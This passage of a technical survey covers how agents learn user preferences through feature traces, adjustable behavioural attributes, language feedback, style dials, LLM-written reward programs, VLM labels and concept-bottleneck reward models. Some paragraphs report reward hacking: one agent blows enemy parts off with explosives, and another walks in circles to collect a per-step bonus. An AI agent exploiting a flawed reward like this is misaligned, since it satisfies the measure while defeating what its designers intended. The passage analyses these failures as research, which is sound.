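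These results support having users name the reason for a choice, but in both studies the system could already recognise every feature. Neither study therefore measured the effort of teaching a new feature, which is what PRESCA uses its questions for. The mushroom task also involved single choices instead of behaviour over time, and the participants applied somebody else's preferences.

### Teaching a robot new concepts and features

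Andreea Bobu and various co-authors have studied how people can teach concepts to robots. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) taught a robot arm nine spatial concepts, such as "near", "above" and "upright", from yes-or-no labels. The arm's camera produces a cloud of points in space, and a classifier for such data needs thousands of labels. During training, a simulator also provides the exact position of each object. The researchers trained a small classifier on these positions, used it to label 80,000 simulated scenes, and then trained the classifier for camera data on the labeled scenes.

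This study provides some of the evidence that the PRESCA test lacks. For seven of the nine concepts, random scenes gave an average of only eight positives for every hundred negatives. For most concepts, classifiers trained on random scenes did much worse than those trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. One remedy was to change a scene already labelled positive slightly and ask about the result, much as PRESCA walks a few steps from a seed. This improved accuracy, especially when there were few labels. The classifiers also tolerated 1% to 10% of the answers being wrong, but not 25%.

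After 500 labels, the classifiers were right at least 80% of the time for most concepts. That may be enough to put a mug near a can, but it might not be for the ladder agent, which takes the forbidden route if the classifier misses one state out of two. As with PRESCA, a program answered the questions, and its random mistakes may not resemble people's mistakes.

Yes-or-no labels suit a concept with a clear boundary, but a robot carrying coffee past a laptop needs a feature that varies with its distance from the laptop. People are unreliable at assigning exact numbers to such a feature, so Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, asked them for "feature traces" instead. The person moves the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. Each state on the trace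 should have a higher feature value than the states after it. A neural network learns these values from pairs of states using the Bradley-Terry formula, with each state's feature value in place of a clip's total reward.

A trace of 31 states, about the average length, gives 465 such pairs. Training also pushes all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low value.

The robot can detect when it lacks a feature. Suppose its only feature is height above the table, and a person pushes the arm away from the laptop. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in height. If the real push was much stronger, the person was probably correcting something else, so the robot asks for traces. This works only if the known features explain the correction badly. An agent that can attribute the ladder owner's criticism to the broken ladder would still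 be unlikely to ask.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features, giving ten traces for each by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse because the pandemic kept them from using the real one. The learned features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network was, and not significantly worse than those the researchers taught in the same simulator. When the robot lacked only one feature, these traces led to a more accurate reward than the one a neural network learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot. This advantage disappeared when all the features came from the participants. The result fits PRESCA's approach of adding one concept to an existing vocabulary, although the researchers told people which features to teach and supplied the corrections that set the weights.

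Bobu and her co-authors expected traces to be awkward for features that change abruptly, such as constraints, and for abstract ones such as comfort. Being in the storage area is a feature that changes abruptly, so the area's owner would do better with PRESCA's labels.

A shared vocabulary also lets the robot ask about something the user forgot. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who demonstrates how to carry a cup but lets its distance from a laptop vary. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and the robot can't tell which from the demonstrations. The system looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been attending to them, and a language model helps it leave out irrelevant ones. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.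 In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this kind of explanation than when they received no guidance or only watched the robot. PRESCA has no such step, so if the owner forgets to mention the storage area, the agent walks through it.

All of these methods require somebody to single out one concept at a time. For people who can't, *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses judgements of similarity instead. The person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most alike. A network learns to describe each movement by a short list of numbers, with similar lists for similar movements. The robot then learns each user's reward from comparisons, using these lists as input.

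Ten people answered 100 similarity questions each. A network trained on their pooled answers produced lists of numbers that predicted the two features that mattered, distance from the table and from the laptop, about twice as well as lists from an untrained network. The lists also helped predict the choices of a person whose similarity judgements the network had not been trained on. The gain was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to judge movement in three dimensions on a flat screen, or to decide which feature should count for more. The numbers have no names, so a user who wants the arm to stay further from the laptop cannot ask for that in words and has to go back to comparing movements.

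## Turning named qualities of behaviour up or down (2022 to 2023)

PRESCA's concepts are either true or false, which suits a concept like being in the storage area, but softness of movement comes in degrees. The household robot's owner, who can name softness but not define it, may not know how soft they want the movement to be until they see the robot move.

Guan and colleagues call such qualities relative behavioural attributes. An attribute has a name that user and agent share, as PRESCA's concepts do, but the agent learns what the name means from comparisons of clips, much as a reward model does. Christiano's raters said which clip they preferred, whereas here they say which clip is softer. That answer does not depend on what anyone wants, so the agent's builders can collect the labels before the first user arrives and use them for anyone, whether they want a soft walk or a heavy one.

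Each user starts from the finished attributes. The agent shows a clip of its current behaviour, and the user either accepts it or asks for more or less of a named attribute. The system then changes the reward, updates the policy and shows a new clip. Guan and colleagues developed two ways of turning this request into a reward.

### Scoring every clip on every attribute

In their global method, a neural network gives each state $s$ a score $f(s,\alpha)$ for attribute $\alpha$. The strength of the attribute in a clip $\tau$ is the sum of these scores:

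$$\zeta(\tau,\alpha) = \sum_{s \in \tau} f(s,\alpha)$$

The builder marks which clip in each pair shows more of the attribute, and the network trains on these labelled pairs. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with attribute strengths in place of total rewards.

Every clip now has a list of strengths $v(\tau)$, with one number per attribute. A second network learns a reward $r(s \mid v^*)$ that depends on a target list $v^*$. A clip should earn a higher total reward the closer its strengths are to the target. Training this network takes no further human labels. The system draws three clips, uses the strengths of the first as the target, and prefers clip $\tau_1$ to clip $\tau_2$ if

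$$\lVert v(\tau_1)-v^*\rVert < \lVert v(\tau_2)-v^*\rVert - \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a small margin that leaves out near-ties.

Users do not have to set the target numbers themselves. For each attribute, the system keeps a lower and an upper limit, which start at the weakest and strongest values among the recorded clips, and sets the target halfway between them. If the user answers "more", the system raises the lower limit to the current target, and if the user answers "less", it lowers the upper limit to that target. This binary search halves the remaining range with every answer.

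### One round of "softer"

Suppose softness and step size both run from −10 to 10. The robot first walks with a target of (0, 0), and the owner says "softer". The lower limit for softness rises to 0, and the new softness target is halfway between 0 and 10, so $v^*$ becomes (5, 0). The table compares three possible walks under the new target.

| Walk | Softness | Step size | Distance from (5, 0) |
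|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6.0 |

A well-trained reward gives walk A the highest total. Walk C has exactly the right softness but comes last because its steps are much longer, which the owner did not ask for. If the owner finds the new walk too soft, the upper limit drops to 5 and the next target is 2.5. After three answers about softness, the remaining range is 2.5 points wide, an eighth of the original.

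### Editing a reference clip

The global method needs a fixed list of attributes, because the target has one score for each. Guan and colleagues' local method removes the scores and learns to edit behaviour. Its reward $r(s \mid \alpha, h, \tau_c)$ depends on the attribute $\alpha$, the direction $h$ (more or less) and the clip $\tau_c$ the user has just watched. A second network compresses that clip into a short list of numbers.

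The builder supplies pairs of clips, $\tau_c$ and $\tau_t$, that are the same except that $\tau_t$ shows slightly more or less of one attribute. Training again uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the reward function scores $\tau_t$ higher than other clips drawn at random from the recordings.

When the owner says "softer", the highest reward should go to a walk that is noticeably softer than the last one and has the same step size. If the builder's pairs differ by about 2 points, the local method takes four rounds to get from a softness of 0 to 8, while the global method reaches 7.5 in two. The local method's training pairs are also harder to collect, since the builder must find clips that differ in only one respect and decide what counts as a small change.

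### Corrections against comparisons

Guan and colleagues tested both methods in four simulated domains with nine attributes between them:

- a two-legged robot (step size and softness)
- a robot arm that imitates how people lift heavy objects (speed and unsteadiness)
- a car changing lanes (sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind)
- a snake (width of its bends, compression of its body and speed)

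In each domain they drew 20 target behaviours that were missing from the training clips. A trial succeeded if the agent came close enough to the target within 500 answers. The tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten levels.

The baseline learned a reward from ordinary comparisons, as in Christiano's system and PEBBLE. The researchers favoured it in two ways. Instead of retraining the agent after each answer, they sampled many clips from the policies behind the recordings and took the one with the highest predicted reward. They also tried several ways of choosing questions and reported the best results.

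The table gives Guan and colleagues' figures for the success rate and, after the comma, the average number of answers in successful trials. In two versions, the system received a short description of the attribute instead of its position in a list.

| Method | Lane change | Robot arm | Snake | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, attribute by number | 95%, 4.0 | 100%, 2.8 | 85%, 4.2 | 100%, 3.8 |
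| Global, attribute in words | 100%, 3.1 | 100%, 2.5 | 80%, 6.4 | 95%, 3.8 |
| Local, attribute by number | 70%, 7.1 | 70%, 12.2 | 55%, 6.5 | 95%, 5.5 |
| Local, attribute in words | 90%, 5.8 | 80%, 10.8 | 60%, 4.2 | 90%, 5.2 |
| Comparisons | 100%, 162.3 | 60%, 159.5 | 5%, no average | 100%, 84.6 |

The comparison is clearest for the two-legged robot, where the global method and the baseline both reached all 20 targets, but the baseline needed about 23 times as many answers. Elsewhere the averages exclude failures, which makes a method that fails often look better than it is. For example, the local method's average of 4.2 answers on the snake covers only the 60% of targets it reached. The baseline reached one of the 20 snake targets.

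The researchers then made the tolerance five to ten times stricter. Binary search should need two or three more halvings per attribute to meet it, and the numbered version of the global method took about three or four more answers. But its success rate fell to between 55% and 80%, and the baseline's fell to 35% or less in every domain.

### When the labels pay for themselves

These counts leave out the builder's work. Guan and colleagues found that the global method needed about 200 labelled clips to learn two attributes. If one label takes as much effort as one answer from a user, the labelling is worthwhile once users have saved 200 answers in total. Each user saves about 81 answers on the two-legged robot, so the total passes 200 with the third user. It does so with the second user on the lane change and the robot arm, where each user saves about 158 and 157 answers respectively.

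The "200 labelled clips" are 200 clips together with their order on each attribute. In the experiment, a program worked out the order from measurements, so no person had to judge it. A person would need to make 400 judgements to rate each clip once on each of two attributes. Sorting the clips completely by comparing pairs would take at least 1,245 comparisons per attribute, or about 2,490 in total, because 200 clips have about $2^{1245}$ possible orders.

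| Domain | 200 labels | 400 ratings | 2,490 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | 3 users | 5 users | 31 users |
| Lane change | 2 users | 3 users | 16 users |
| Robot arm | 2 users | 3 users | 16 users |

The builder probably doesn't need a complete ordering, so the last column is a pessimistic estimate. A manufacturer with thousands of customers could still easily justify the effort, but a laboratory adjusting one robot for one person would do better with comparisons.

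A correction requires watching one clip and choosing an attribute and a direction, whereas a comparison requires watching two clips and choosing between them. The system has to update the agent after every correction before it can show the next clip, but it can collect many comparisons between updates. Paid staff do the labelling, while the customer makes the comparisons.

### A test that suited the vocabulary

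Every target in the experiment was a combination of attribute strengths, so the vocabulary could express everything the simulated user wanted. A real owner might object to something the builder had not thought of, such as the robot swinging its arms, and could keep asking for more or less softness without getting what they wanted. The baseline had to learn which differences between clips mattered from the answers it received, but it could in principle have learned about the arms too.

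Guan and colleagues tried to discover attributes without labels by training a network to compress clips. The network grouped clips that looked alike but did not arrange them in any meaningful order, so somebody still has to choose and label the attributes. They suggest that users could label a new attribute in exceptional cases. This would take 200 clips, which is comparable to the 303 labels PRESCA needed for the storage area.

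A program also simulated the user. It judged softness by how fast the robot moved and how fast its feet landed, so in this test softness did have a formula. The recorded clips were artificial too, made by hand-coded motions or by agents with carefully designed rewards. The results show that the methods can recover a measurable quality from ordered clips. They don't show whether people agree on which of two walks is softer, or whether people correct the robot consistently. Consistency matters a great deal in binary search because one mistaken "softer" rules out the half of the range that contains the target.

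Both methods failed more often near the extremes. In one trial with the two-legged robot, the system raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps didn't lengthen and the search got stuck. The attribute scores were accurate even at the extremes, so the researchers attribute the failures to the reward network. Learning the scores takes one ordering of the clips per attribute, but the reward network has to learn a different ordering for every possible target. The local method sometimes just repeated the reference clip, for example when the user asked for a softer walk while the robot was taking very long steps.

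### Attributes that people labelled

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *AlignDiff*, objected that this approach requires retraining or fine-tuning the agent whenever the user changes a setting. They also objected that the reward scores one step at a time, although a quality like softness depends on the whole movement. Guan and colleagues had to combine five consecutive states into one before their system could detect the arm's unsteadiness.

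AlignDiff also learns attribute strengths from comparisons, but its network reads the whole clip and rates each attribute from 0 to 1. The network then rates a large set of recordings, and the rated recordings train a diffusion model, a network that produces new examples by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The user sets target strengths for some attributes and leaves the rest open. At each step the model generates several possible continuations with roughly those strengths, and the agent carries out the first step of the one closest to the targets. The user can change the targets during a run without retraining, but generating the continuations is slow.

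A hundred crowd workers supplied the labels, 4,000 for each of three simulated robots. They watched pairs of three-second clips and said which showed more of each attribute. One attribute was "humanness", for which the researchers had no formula. To test the result, the researchers made three videos with one attribute set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and asked 424 other people to put them in order.

| Method | Correct order, scripted labels | Correct order, human labels |
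|---|---|---|
| AlignDiff | 73.9% | 85.0% |
| Learned attribute reward with standard offline training | 29.9% | 24.9% |

Random guessing would give the correct order 17% of the time. For humanness, people sorted AlignDiff's videos correctly 83% of the time, which is good evidence that a system can learn a quality that people recognise but can't define. The second row is Dong and colleagues' adaptation of Guan's approach, trained entirely on recordings, so its results are weak evidence of how well the original would have done.

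They also tested how many labels the system needs, using scripted labels for a one-legged robot with two attributes. Cutting the number from 10,000 to 2,000 barely changed how closely the robot matched its targets, but cutting it to 500 reduced their score for this by 16%. The builder may therefore have to do more of the work than Guan's 200 clips suggest.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, includes this kind of attribute labelling alongside comparisons and ratings. It shows an agent changing its speed and height as its targets change every 200 steps.

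### Asking a real robot to move faster

The simulated users had to pick attributes from a list. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, let people type requests such as "move farther from the stove". Their system represents each clip $\tau$ as a point $\phi(\tau)$ and each sentence $l$ as a direction $\psi(l)$. It trains on pairs of clips with a sentence describing how they differ, by minimising

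$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\psi(l)^\top(\phi(\tau_B)-\phi(\tau_A))}}$$

This makes a sentence's vector point from the first clip to the second. When a user comments on a clip, $\phi(\tau)+\psi(l)$ represents an imaginary clip that follows the advice. The system learns a reward that ranks this imaginary clip above the real one and above those that other sentences would have produced, on the assumption that the user mentioned what mattered most.

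Ten people tried this with a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Each answered 20 questions by typing requests and 20 by comparing clips. Over the session, they rated the behaviour learned from their requests significantly higher than the behaviour learned from their comparisons. Each request, including typing, took 11.3% less time than a comparison. Nine people found requests time-efficient and one found comparisons time-efficient, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than requests (six).

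This is a much smaller advantage than the 23-fold saving in Guan's simulation, but the two studies measure different things, since one counts answers until success and the other fixes the number of answers. The arm also chose its behaviour from only 32 recordings, so 20 comparisons may have been enough to find a fairly good one. Yang and colleagues' system also needed preparation, with 321 recorded movements and 496 sentences built around three features the researchers had chosen, and it could not follow advice about objects missing from that material. The system picked its clips at random. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to choose its questions actively.

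Words are less useful for specifying how much of a quality a user wants. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), a study of text generation, 11 of 12 participants had trouble expressing degree in words, and 11 preferred sliders for qualities like warmth or formality.

### Dials that work while the agent runs

Recent systems give the user something close to a slider. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, add adjustable "styles" to a fixed reward for the task:

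$$r(s,a;\theta) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \sum_i \theta_i\, r_i(s,a)$$

Each $r_i$ rewards one style, and $\theta_i$ sets how strongly. The policy receives $\theta$ as an input and trains on many values of it, so a user can change $\theta$ later without retraining. If one $\theta_i$ set the penalty for the storage area, the owner of the ladder agent could raise the penalty until the agent switched to the planks, and would not have to count steps.

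In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the dials for saving fuel and tyres delayed pit stops by up to 60% but added two to three seconds per lap. In the action game Horizon Forbidden West, one agent learned 20 fighting styles and switched between weapons in less than a second on average. A strong setting can interfere with the task. The agent's win rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40% as users turned up the preference for hand-to-hand combat. Capobianco and colleagues leave that trade-off to the user, who can see the effect and lower the setting.

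Programmers wrote all the style rewards by hand, so this method suits easily measured qualities such as tyre wear better than softness or humanness. It is also open to the usual mistakes in reward design. The reward for removing parts from enemy machines also counted parts the agent destroyed, so the agent blew them off with explosives. Settings can also conflict. *UBCL* (2025) trains a single game-playing policy to match a list of target statistics, and the policy sometimes misses a target when resources are short or players' goals clash.

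Other researchers adjust behaviour by changing the internal activity of an existing model. Robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) finds parts of such a network associated with words like "slow" and "fast" and changes their activity while a real robot arm is moving. The "slow" setting produced the slowest movements, but "fast" looked much like the robot's normal behaviour, possibly because the model already treated its normal speed as fast.

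Changing the activations of these internal parts by a constant amount can make the robot fail at its task. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore uses a feedback controller to adjust the change continuously, as a thermostat regulates heating. The robot then completed its task more often while still moving in the requested way.

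## Language models and concept-based reward models (2023 to 2026)

Teaching an agent a new concept with PRESCA, or a new attribute with Guan's methods, takes hundreds of labels. Since about 2023, researchers have used pretrained models to avoid much of this labeling. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and code, can turn a sentence into a program. A vision-language model is also trained on images and can answer questions about them. Both can partly understand a phrase like "storage area" without further training, so users can describe what they want in their own words.

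The agent still learns from a reward. The pretrained model turns the user's sentence into that reward, either by writing it or by supplying the labels used to train another network to predict it.

### From a sentence to a reward program

Suppose the ladder's owner types "deliver the ladder, but stay out of the storage area". A language model could answer with a function like this one, which the training program runs after every step:

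```python
def reward_fn(info, reward, memory):
    if info["agent_pos"] in STORAGE_SQUARES:
        reward -= 2
    if info["carrying"] == "planks" and not memory.get("had_planks"):
        reward += 0.2
        memory["had_planks"] = True
    return reward, memory
```

The first rule is the penalty from the earlier ladder examples. The second is a small bonus for finding the planks. The memory lasts for one episode and stops the agent from collecting the bonus twice.

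The language model has linked the owner's words to the names of variables, but not to the agent's observations. An engineer still had to make the agent's position available and list the squares of the storage area. The size of the penalty is also a guess unless the model is given the reward for picking up the broken ladder, which is 2.

Eureka, the best-known system of this kind, gives the language model the environment's source code, where it could find such a bonus. The model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the function using a summary of the training statistics. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Text2Reward, a similar system that also takes corrections from people, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

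### Programs that reward the wrong thing

Eureka searches through hundreds of candidate rewards to find a good one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why individual candidates fail. Agents had to solve small grid puzzles, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal, with a built-in reward only at the end. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote additional rewards. It either had one attempt or could revise its function up to three times after short training runs, when it was shown the results and warnings about likely faults. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

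| Puzzle | No added reward | One attempt | With revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two puzzles, the agent did best with no help. On DoorKey, the 58.3% averages results from very good and very bad reward functions. When the researchers trained five agents on each of five generated functions, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results.

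The reward functions had two recurring kinds of fault. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles collecting it and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. Randløv and Alstrøm made the same mistake with their bicycle agent in 1998. Other functions misrepresented the environment, for instance by mixing up the numbers for different actions. These errors disappeared once the prompt fully described every action and variable.

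The warnings about faults seem to have mattered more than the chance to revise. When the model received only the success rate and average reward before each revision, success on KeyCorridor was 11.5%. A fixed list of common faults raised it to 70.7%, which is not reliably different from the 86.7% with a specific diagnosis. Wang and colleagues then gave the list to the one-attempt version too, and compared the two versions using three language models on two puzzles. On KeyCorridor, revising raised success from 84.2% to 99.9% with Claude Opus 5 but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% with Haiku. None of the six differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

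The automatic diagnosis can also make the reward worse. It flags a possible fault when the agent earns a lot of reward but rarely succeeds. Two running tasks had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero. The warning therefore appeared every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

With personal preferences, the diagnosis would have the opposite weakness of missing violations. An agent that cuts through the storage area against the owner's wishes still delivers the ladder, so its success rate is perfect and the diagnosis detects no problem. Someone would have to add avoiding the storage area to the definition of success, which requires a way to detect that area.

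### Labelling pictures in the user's place

A vision-language model can make the comparisons that Christiano's contractors made, working directly from images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses one to turn a sentence such as "open the drawer" into a shaping potential for a robot arm.

Their system draws two random images from the agent's experience and puts them in a prompt with the sentence. The model lists what the images have in common, describes how they differ with respect to the goal, and ends with a number that means "first", "second" or "no preference". A second network learns a score $\hat r(s)$ for each image from these answers through the Bradley-Terry formula, with single images in place of clips. The potential is

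$$\Phi(s) = \frac{0.9}{1+e^{-\hat r(s)}}$$

and zero in a final state. Suppose an image of the gripper far from the drawer scores 0 and one of the gripper on the handle scores 2. Their potentials are 0.45 and 0.79, so with $\gamma = 1$ the agent gains 0.34 by reaching for the handle and loses it again by letting go. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

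To save computing time, Müller and Kudenko used small models that run on a single graphics card. Across seven tasks, only 48% to 75% of the models' labels were correct, while always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. One model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders. Agents still learned faster than agents with no shaping on the five tasks where the labels were better than chance. On the button-pressing task, where 59% of the labels were correct, they also learned faster than with an expert-designed reward. The gain was slight on the two tasks where the labels were at chance level.

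Because the shaping is potential-based, bad labels can slow learning but do not change the best policy. When the researchers made every label wrong in one test, the agents started badly but still learned to open a door. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, adds the learned score to the reward directly. With labels from the same small models, it helped on two tasks and interfered with learning on three others.

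This protection does not help the ladder's owner, who wants a different route to become the best one. For that to happen, the reward itself must include the model's judgements, as it does in RL-VLM-F, so the model's mistakes also affect the reward.

Larger models can label better but cost more per question, and they often decline to answer when two images look alike. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects pairs that the vision-language model should be able to tell apart. It starts training with a reward that the model helps create, then switches to one learned from the model's comparisons. It averaged an 88.9% success rate on object-handling tasks, 23.3 percentage points above the baselines, and learned three tasks entirely on a real robot. These tasks have clear goals, such as putting an object in the right place, so they do not test whether the labels capture how a particular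 person wants the robot to move.

### Reward models that pass through named concepts

A network trained on a vision-language model's labels still returns a single unexplained score. A concept bottleneck makes that score interpretable. The network first predicts how strongly each concept in a short, named list applies, then calculates the score from those predictions alone.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model of this kind for written answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward is

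$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is the predicted strength of concept $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, which depends on the prompt. The ten concepts include correctness, readability, safety and verbosity.

Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for verbosity, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 1 and 0.5, their rewards are 1.00 and 1.05, so the second answer ranks higher despite its lower correctness score. A user can see why and can correct this in two ways. If the second answer is actually short, its verbosity score is wrong and the user can change it. If the score is right but the user doesn't care for long answers, they can set the verbosity weight to zero, which changes the rewards to 0.9 and 0.6. With an ordinary reward model, they would have to supply new comparisons, and training on those might not fix the error.

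The concepts need labels as well as names. In Laguna's system, a label says which of two answers shows more of one concept. With ten concepts, every pair of answers could need ten labels, so the system asks only for those it expects to learn most from. Like Christiano's ensemble, it looks for questions on which several plausible versions of the model disagree. Each version gives its own probability $p_m$ that the first answer shows more of the concept, and the system calculates

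$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $M$ probabilities and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for certainty. If two versions give 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both give 0.5, the gain is zero.

Laguna and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. The system requested 320 labels at a time. Its concept predictions improved faster than with random requests, which made its explanations more trustworthy, but its predictions of the preferred answer were about equally accurate either way.

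No person supplied these labels. A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers on each concept, and the researchers calculated the "preferences" as a weighted sum of its ratings. The ten concepts were therefore certain to be enough to predict these preferences, but they might not be enough for a person who dislikes an answer's tone. Laguna and colleagues also warn that a bottleneck can leak, meaning that a number labelled "readability" may carry other information that helps predict the preference. A user who changes that number then changes more than readability.

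### Choosing the concepts that matter for decisions

A language model can list hundreds of concepts in a minute, too many for a user to check the score of each one. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) presents a method for choosing a small set automatically. The method is for agents that, like those in LICORICE, choose every action based on a list of named concepts, not for reward models.

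A concept matters if leaving it out would make the agent confuse states that need different actions. Without "has ladder", for example, an agent at the target could not tell whether to drop the ladder or go and get one. Raman and colleagues measure how costly it is to confuse states $s$ and $s'$ by the largest difference in the value of any action:

$$D(s,s') = \max_a \big|\,Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\,\big|$$

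The algorithm searches for the $k$ concepts that minimize the sum of $D$ over all confused pairs. If the worst confused pair differs by $\epsilon$, the resulting policy loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value. This guarantee is weak when $\gamma$ is close to 1, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is $20{,}000\epsilon$.

The tests used five environments, including the Atari games Pong and Boxing and a simulation of insulin dosing, with a quarter of the available concepts selected. When the agent knew every concept's true value, the method beat random selection and two simpler rules in four of the five environments. Its reward was higher than the next-best method's by 28% on a key-and-door grid, 44% on insulin dosing and only 5% on Boxing, and it did poorly on Pong. Accurate detection mattered as much as good selection. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent using three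 concepts scored at most 43 out of 100 when its detectors were right 85% of the time, and 77 when they were right 95% of the time.

A user can correct such an agent while it runs. If the agent wrongly records that it is outside the storage area, changing that entry can change its next action without retraining. In simulated tests on deliberately weakened agents, a program corrected a random half of the concepts. Afterwards, agents with the selected concepts earned 87% more on the key-and-door grid than agents with any other selection, though the advantage was 4% on Pong and 0.5% on Boxing.

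The values $Q$ come from a policy trained on the task's reward, which may not reflect the owner's preferences. If that reward has no penalty for the storage area, two states on either side of its boundary may have nearly the same values, and the algorithm could discard the one concept the owner needs. The algorithm can identify that concept as relevant only if the reward already includes the owner's preference.

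### Asking people for their reasons

A user who chooses between clips can also give the reason for the choice. Basu's and Peng's studies showed that this helps when the system can already detect every feature. Two studies from 2026 apply this approach to agents that learn from images or recorded movements.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues taught an agent to drive a simulated racing car without leaving the road (*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, 2026). To avoid real accidents during training, they first used 600 recorded drives to train a world model, a network that predicts the next image from the current one and the driver's action. A person then drove inside this model for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The system cut these drives into clips of 20 steps and showed them in pairs.

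For each pair, the person said whether each clip was safe, and chose a favourite only if both were. The answers became targets for the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip:

| First clip | Second clip | Preferred | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | (not asked) | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (not asked) | 0.5 |

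Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model meets a target of 0.75 when the first clip's total reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than the second's. It can never reach a target of 1, so training keeps pushing safe and unsafe clips further apart. The reason for a preference therefore indicates how strong it is, which an ordinary comparison does not. Two unsafe clips still count as equal, even if one car only brushes the kerb and the other drives off across the grass.

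One person answered 500 queries, taking an average of 7.9 seconds each, compared with 7.4 seconds for plain comparisons that allowed ties. Over ten test drives, the agent trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on plain comparisons. It also slowed down for bends and earned significantly less reward than the agent trained with ties. In a harder version with potholes and other cars, users could rank the dangers by giving them different targets, but the dangers were not independent. An agent with a less strict target for hitting cars also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

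The stored result is still a neural network with no entry for "grass". The agent coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when they changed both. It had probably learned to stay on grey and avoid green.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reasons for each preference as named labels, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". Their data come from 350 comparisons of paths taken by a simulated off-road robot towards a goal. One network learns to predict both the preferred path and the reasons. Optional regularisation penalises predicted rewards that are large or change abruptly from step to step. The robot then trains on the task's own reward plus the learned reward, which is weighted by 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators also judged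 the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' approval, weight 0.1 | Annotators' approval, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
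| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons roughly doubled the annotators' approval at the lower weight and nearly tripled it at the higher one. But regularisation, which requires nothing from the user, did at least as well on its own, and adding reasons to it did not raise approval. The reasons may have helped mainly by keeping the network from overfitting to 350 answers. They do seem to have made the robot keep slightly more distance from obstacles, and that distance was largest with all three.

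Nayak's network calculates the reward and the reasons separately from the same internal features. A user can see that "safe clearance" is the predicted reason, but changing this prediction would not change the reward. Laguna's bottleneck calculates the reward only from such predictions, so changing one would change the reward.

### Written principles and rubrics

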